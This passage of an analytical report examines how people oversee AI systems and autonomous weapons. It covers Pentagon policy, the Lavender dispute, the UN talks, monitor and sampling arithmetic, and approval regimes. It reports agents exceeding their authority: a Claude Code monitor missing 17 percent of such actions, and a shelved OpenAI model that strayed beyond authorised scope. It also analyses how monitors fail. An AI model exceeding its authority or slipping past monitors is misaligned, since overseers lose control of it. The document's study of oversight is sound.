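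On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for the whole military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. It also says that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create the command under existing law, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* questioned whether the annual defence bill would support the plan.

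MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which the officials in charge promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which ones to expand. These are sensible tests of whether a weapon destroys its targets, but a drone could win every competition even if its operator couldn't stop it from attacking the wrong vehicle. To test that control, the organisers would have to include targets that the drone should leave alone, and orders to abort.

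An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, gives some reason to doubt that such checks will happen. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 officials can't represent 300 projects. However, the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 positions by February, and that shortage affects the whole department.

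### Speed and human judgment

The military case for speed is strongest in defence. If a ship's crew has 30 seconds to stop a missile and spends them waiting for approval, people on board may die. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, so that its operators can't send approval. Commanders fear that an opponent with more autonomous weapons would act before their own staff could respond.

Waiting for approval to field a weapon also carries risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order directing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The order requires approving officials to reuse another command's test results when the threat is the same, and it bans repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk. It leaves the rules on when to fire unchanged. Reusing results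 and skipping repeat reviews saves time on familiar hardware but is riskier for learned software, because the same enemy drone may look different over a city than over a desert, and finding out whether an update was material may require a new test.

The effectiveness of cheap drones is a weaker argument for speed than it first appears. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. But a remote pilot can choose a drone's target, so the estimate is little evidence of how much autonomy adds.

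AI could also prevent some human mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. The Pentagon is investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. A map check might not have prevented that strike, but it would take little effort and would leave the decision with a person.

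The case for human judgment begins with the law of war. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Proportionality is especially hard to automate because someone must compare the military value of an attack with the civilian harm it will probably cause, and there is no agreed formula for the comparison.

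Predictability also matters, because someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts this with firing a rifle, where the shooter knows roughly where the bullet will go, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he can imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". He was asking for evidence of how the weapon behaves, which having a person approve each strike wouldn't provide.

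A crew facing an incoming missile cannot control how long it has to decide. But if software produces a long list of buildings or people to attack, the time for each review depends mostly on how many strikes commanders want and how many reviewers they assign.

### Disputed target reviews in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. He cited six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the officers, the review mainly confirmed that the target was a man, although an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

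The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does, but not necessarily about how long the reviews took, because a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how much time officers spent on it. Time-stamped records of the reviews could settle that question if the military let outsiders examine them.

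If the officer's account is right, the number of targets didn't require such short reviews. Reviewing 60 targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and would take five hours at five minutes each. That still fits into a working day, though the officer may have had other duties.

### The November conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and a group of experts will recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

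Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate". The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block any agreement. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

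The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable, and restricts the rest. A ban on targeting people would be fairly easy to interpret. To enforce a ban on unpredictable weapons, governments would first have to agree on how to test predictability, and the methods for testing AI agents aren't ready for that. Meanwhile, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others.

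### How people supervise software agents

The data on software agents is better and comes mostly from programming. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. As with the caseworker, agreement alone doesn't show whether users considered the requests carefully.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month earlier, found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before control returns to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1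 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a user may interrupt because she has changed her mind, and the data don't show how many dangerous actions went unnoticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up. Anthropic was studying its own product, whose users can often test the agent's code and undo a bad change. A benefits office shouldn't assume its staff would notice a wrongly rejected claim as easily.

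### Substitutes for approving every action

If nobody can approve each action, an organisation can still give people other kinds of control. Each kind needs its own evidence.

| Substitute | What a person still does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Decides what the system may do, where and for how long | Determined attempts to make it break the limits, and a count of harmful actions within them |
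| Review of samples | Looks for patterns of error afterwards | The reviewer's measured catch rate, and the damage that builds up before she finds a fault |
| Automated monitors | Responds to alarms | Missed cases and false alarms at real volume, and the time between an alarm and a stop |
| Reversible actions | Undoes mistakes | Rehearsed reversals, and data on how quickly people notice mistakes |

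Limits are most useful when they cap the damage a system can do. A benefits office that lets a software agent stop at most 50 people's payments a day knows the maximum number it could wrongly stop, even if it doesn't know how often the agent is wrong. A commander can similarly limit where and when a weapon operates, what types of target it attacks and how many attacks it makes.

A badly chosen limit can still allow a disaster, even with a person in the loop. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that its criteria for such missiles were based on the many types available worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. This gave the operators a misleading picture, and they had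 about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

Reviewing random samples can reveal a recurring fault, but slowly. Suppose an office's agents take 6,000 actions an hour, a fault spoils 1 percent of them, and one reviewer examines 12 random actions an hour. She must review 299 actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one spoiled action. That takes about 25 hours, during which the agents spoil about 1,500 actions. If she recognises only 60 percent of the spoiled actions she sees, she needs about 42 hours for the same chance of detecting the fault, and the agents spoil about 2,500 actions in that time. Sampling therefore can't be the main protection against an action that would be catastrophic even once.

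Automated monitors can examine everything, but people have to respond to their alarms. When Anthropic tested a monitor for Claude Code, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent.

At 6,000 actions an hour, that false alarm rate would produce 24 false alarms an hour, twice as many as one reviewer can examine. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor would catch about one harmful action every two hours and raise 48 false alarms in the same period. The reviewer would have the same problem as the volunteers who missed tools that rarely appeared in their pictures.

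The monitor also has to be fast enough. The OpenAI rule described earlier gives staff 30 minutes to check an alert. An agent that acts every 10 seconds can take another 180 actions in that time, and 1,200 of them can take 216,000. For dangerous actions, the monitor should stop the agent first and let people investigate afterwards. This isn't always safe, since stopping a missile defence system by mistake could be as bad as letting it fire by mistake.

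Making actions reversible may do the most to make human approval practical again. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it examined on its general service were irreversible, an example being an email sent to a customer. The estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions. At that rate, 48 of 6,000 actions an hour would need approval in advance, and four people could spend five minutes on each. Reviewing all 6,000 at the same pace would take 500 people.

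The Pentagon has adopted a similar division for software, but it sorts changes by danger instead of reversibility. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security. This depends on someone sorting the changes correctly. An office that uses agents also has to watch for combinations of actions, because a deleted file can be restored only until the agent deletes the backup.

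An action is also reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. Michigan took years to refund the money it had wrongly taken. An office could hold each stopped payment for two weeks while it tries to reach the claimant, then count the mistakes found in that period.

Nobody can reverse a strike that has killed someone, so militaries have to rely more on the other substitutes for human review. When the enemy's actions determine how fast a weapon must respond, a military has to depend on narrow limits and on tests of what the weapon does within them. It has more choice about how long to spend reviewing planned attacks. A force that wants to attack 100 targets a day and review each one for an hour needs 13 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

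## Who decides whether the evidence is good enough

A military that spends an hour reviewing each planned attack, or a benefits office that measures how many errors its caseworkers catch, has some evidence about its oversight. Someone then has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. An organisation that already wants to use the system has a reason to be lenient if it decides alone.

### Green's two stages

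Green wants to move the main check from the person who handles each case to the institution that adopts the system. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency must justify the system in writing. The public or an elected body must then review and approve the justification before the agency can use the system.

The agency has to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, however accurate the software is. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests on the task at hand show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development.

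| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Green's scheme would have left people to judge whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency. That judgment takes a lot of discretion, unlike checking whether a claim arrived before the deadline, and nobody had shown that MiDAS could make it.

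Green would also require an agency that plans to combine people with an algorithm to show that the combination works. He would presume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency proved otherwise. Developers would first run laboratory experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then test the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race. Green wrote in 2022 that no existing policy required such experiments before deployment.

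Laboratory experiments can mislead, though. Allegheny County's workers resisted wrong scores better than most laboratory participants resist wrong advice, so a tool that experienced staff would use well might fail a test on laypeople. A caseworker who knows she is in an experiment may also be more careful than she is after working through many files on an ordinary day.

Green models local approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants a surveillance technology must publish a report on it, discuss the report at an open council meeting and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and justifies the final version in light of them.

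These two procedures are less alike than Green implies. Cambridge's council can refuse approval, but under notice and comment the agency makes the final decision itself, and its critics have to persuade a court that it ignored them. A federal agency could follow notice and comment perfectly without anyone outside the agency approving its algorithm.

### Delay, cost, expertise and capture

Public review can take years. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal regulations in 2009 and found they took about four years on average to complete. A vendor might replace its model several times in that period. Green would apply his procedure only to high-stakes uses, and he points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its work in other ways.

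That reply doesn't cover a case like the child protection tool, where waiting probably means more injured children. Green's rule would forbid even a randomised trial of such a tool until the reviewers had approved it. The reviewers could avoid this problem by approving a small trial first and deciding about wider use once they have the results.

Cost is a weaker objection for large agencies. Suppose a thorough review costs $500,000. Michigan's refunds and settlement came to more than $40 million, so reviews would pay for themselves if about one in 80 prevented a failure of that size, even without counting the harm to claimants. A small town that wants software for a few hundred cases a year couldn't justify that cost, and would have to share an evaluation with other towns and add a short local check.

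Few councillors can say whether an AUC of 0.86 is good enough for their local hospital, but they don't need to if an independent evaluator tells them how many patients the system will miss and how many false alarms it will raise. Whether those numbers are acceptable is partly a political question, and councillors are there to answer political questions. But the council needs its own money to hire the evaluator, or it will have to rely on what the vendor tells it.

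Capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests they are supposed to check, is harder to prevent. Organised interests can also flood a public consultation. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal federal internet rules were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. An elected council can be lobbied too, but its members vote in public, and a published justification gives opponents specific claims to challenge.

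### Gates that already exist

Several existing approval processes meet part of what Green asks for. They differ mainly in who checks the evidence and who can approve a system without that check.

| Gate | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it | What happens if it is missing | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of medical devices | The manufacturer | FDA staff | The FDA can refuse clearance, which makes selling the device illegal | The FDA, for exempt types of device and in emergencies |
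| EU AI Act, most sensitive uses | The provider | The provider, though authorities may inspect later | Authorities can fine the provider or take the system off the market | A national authority, temporarily and for exceptional reasons such as public security |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency that uses the system | A reviewer inside the same agency | The agency must stop using the system | The agency's chief AI officer |
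| Public release of an OpenAI model | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI decides | OpenAI |

### Medical devices

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a study with patients or their records. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent) and stated that there was none for 218 (24 percent). Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomised.

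The public summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA saw. Some products also need no trial. For example, a developer can check a program that measures organ size against stored scans with known answers. But many AI devices help patients only if a doctor responds well to the output, and 12 randomised studies for 903 devices is very few.

The FDA never reviews some other software. Since 2016, American law has exempted some programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption makes sense if they do review it, but the maker doesn't have to show that they do. Hundreds of hospitals came to use Epic's first sepsis model, which had no FDA clearance. In 2022, a year after the Michigan study of Epic's model appeared, the FDA wrote in guidance that software that raises an alarm about sepsis counts as a device.

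### High-risk systems in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For most of them, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that it meets the law and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to read the technical file first. Some biometric systems and many medical devices need approval from a notified body, an accredited organisation that the provider usually chooses and pays.

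Self-assessment is quick, and the provider knows the system best. The provider also takes a legal risk by signing, since authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). But the threat of a fine depends on inspections, which may come after the system has rejected thousands of claims.

According to Bauer, the duties for Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028. The Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay both postpones protection and exempts more systems. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply eventually.

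A provider can also argue that its system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider can't rely on human involvement alone, and Bauer reads them as requiring that the person can in fact overturn the output. A caseworker who can overturn any recommendation but has no time to read the file would meet that condition, yet the provider would have shown nothing about how many errors she catches.

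### Federal agencies and audit laws

The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and it excludes national security systems. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet minimum requirements or stop using such systems. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal.

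This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal but lacks the second. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. She is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so she may have to waive a safeguard for a project she championed. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. Outsiders can therefore count the waivers, but they would need the underlying risk assessments to judge whether each one was justified.

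Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results for 18.

This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, and the employer decides whether it does. An employer can decide that its recruiters still make the decisions and post nothing, and nobody can tell from its website whether this is true. Enforcement hasn't made up for this. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while his auditors found at least 17 potential violations.

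SB 315, Illinois's newer audit law, is worth checking for the same weaknesses. An audit protects nobody if a company can decide that the law doesn't cover it or can replace an auditor who reports bad news.

### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation more than 40 years ago to judge independently whether weapons work before troops depend on them. The office must approve test plans and report results for programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). It can also choose to oversee cheaper programmes, which matters for AI because targeting software may cost far less than an aircraft.

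On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the deployment of weapons and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. He also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave immediately and named an acting director from the Navy.

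GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. News reports give other starting figures, from 94 staff to 126 positions, apparently because they count different things. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but partly because some had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates how much oversight was lost.

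The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO did not identify such a case. It adds that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026. The office's staff feared that the armed services could use the fast-track route to avoid tests.

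Hegseth had a case for some cuts. The armed services run their own tests, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the savings are only about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027. Unnamed sources told Defense News that senior leaders were angry about the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. Even if that account is wrong, a tester who knows that the secretary can remove her office's leaders in a day has a reason to soften a bad report.

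Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office took its public reports off its website, including some that had been there for years. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for some details, but the office could withhold those without hiding every report. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, according to the article, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation.

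### Written reasons for refusing

A secretary can also weaken an approval process without cutting its staff, by making it harder to refuse a request than to approve one. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 28, 2026, the order that limits repeat safety reviews, is an example. According to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, any denial must "be documented with a rationale" and go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If officials don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

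The release adds a requirement for officials to explain themselves when they say no or take too long, but not when they approve. Weapons still need safety and legal reviews, and the release states that the memorandum doesn't authorise compromises to public safety.

A reviewer might have results from 30 trials of a drone jammer near an airport, all without interference to aircraft. By the zero-failure formula, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. If she refuses approval, she has to sign an explanation and send it to a unit whose job includes removing obstacles, whereas approval requires only the ordinary forms. She can also issue an interim approval if testing supports "low or manageable risk", and under pressure she may decide that the 30 trials are enough to support that finding.

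Part of this is justified. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, and reviewers previously had little reason to hurry. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesman for the task force says that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Applicants also deserve reasons when an official refuses them. The department could keep that benefit and restore the balance by having approvers write a paragraph on the evidence they relied on and the remaining risk.

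Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected version, dated November 5, directs officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a separate deputy general counsel. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change. In April, the department's inspector general announced an evaluation of counter-drone testing, buying and use, which may still provide an outside check on the results (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026).

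### Developers as their own gatekeepers

American law doesn't generally require a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so the developer usually decides whether the evidence is good enough. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

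This is good evidence that a company's own checks can block a release even when blocking it is expensive. The tests also covered the right kind of failure, in which a capable system exceeds its authority. But outsiders don't know how often the model failed, what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether earlier models passed with similar results. The company could also change its standard before the next release without telling anyone.

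The day after that report, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor would at least add an outside check, but an auditor hired by the company has the same problem as the Nimrod's independent adviser. The accord might still gain some force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception and could try to treat broken promises about safety the same way.

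### Penalties for false claims

Regulators have begun to act against vendors for performance claims they can't support. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the tool was only 53 percent accurate in tests on general writing, and its order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

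A Texas case shows how hard it can be to support a claim about rare errors. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a program that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2024 to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures. The company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support the claim with 95 percent confidence, according to the zero-failure formula. Checking them would take 25,000 hours if a clinician spent five minutes on each.

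These cases make it riskier to advertise a number that no test supports. But hospitals can still buy software whose vendor promises nothing measurable, and a vendor's lawyers may conclude that vague claims are safest.

### Compensation and blame

An injured person who sues has to prove what went wrong inside a system she can't inspect. Bauer notes that the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier, but withdrew it in February 2025. The EU's new strict-liability rules, in the Product Liability Directive, give claimants some of the same help. They require companies to disclose evidence, and they let courts presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company with poor records then has more trouble rebutting the presumption.

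The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a faulty triage tool could sue under it. Someone like Grant Bauserman, whose government wrongly took his money, would have to sue on other grounds, as he did.

Compensation also leaves open who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the person nearest to the system, even though that person had little control over what happened. Elish adapted the term from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

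One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the misleading display.

A later case mostly fits the idea. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

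The sole operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, then charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The safety board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

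Vasquez bore some of the blame, but Green argues that an operator's responsibility should depend on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to do the job. He also argues that leaders who adopt a system without evidence about this shouldn't be able to shift the blame to operators. If Arizona had asked Uber for that evidence before the tests, the company would have had to show that one person could keep watching an uneventful road for hours, even though Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people can't.
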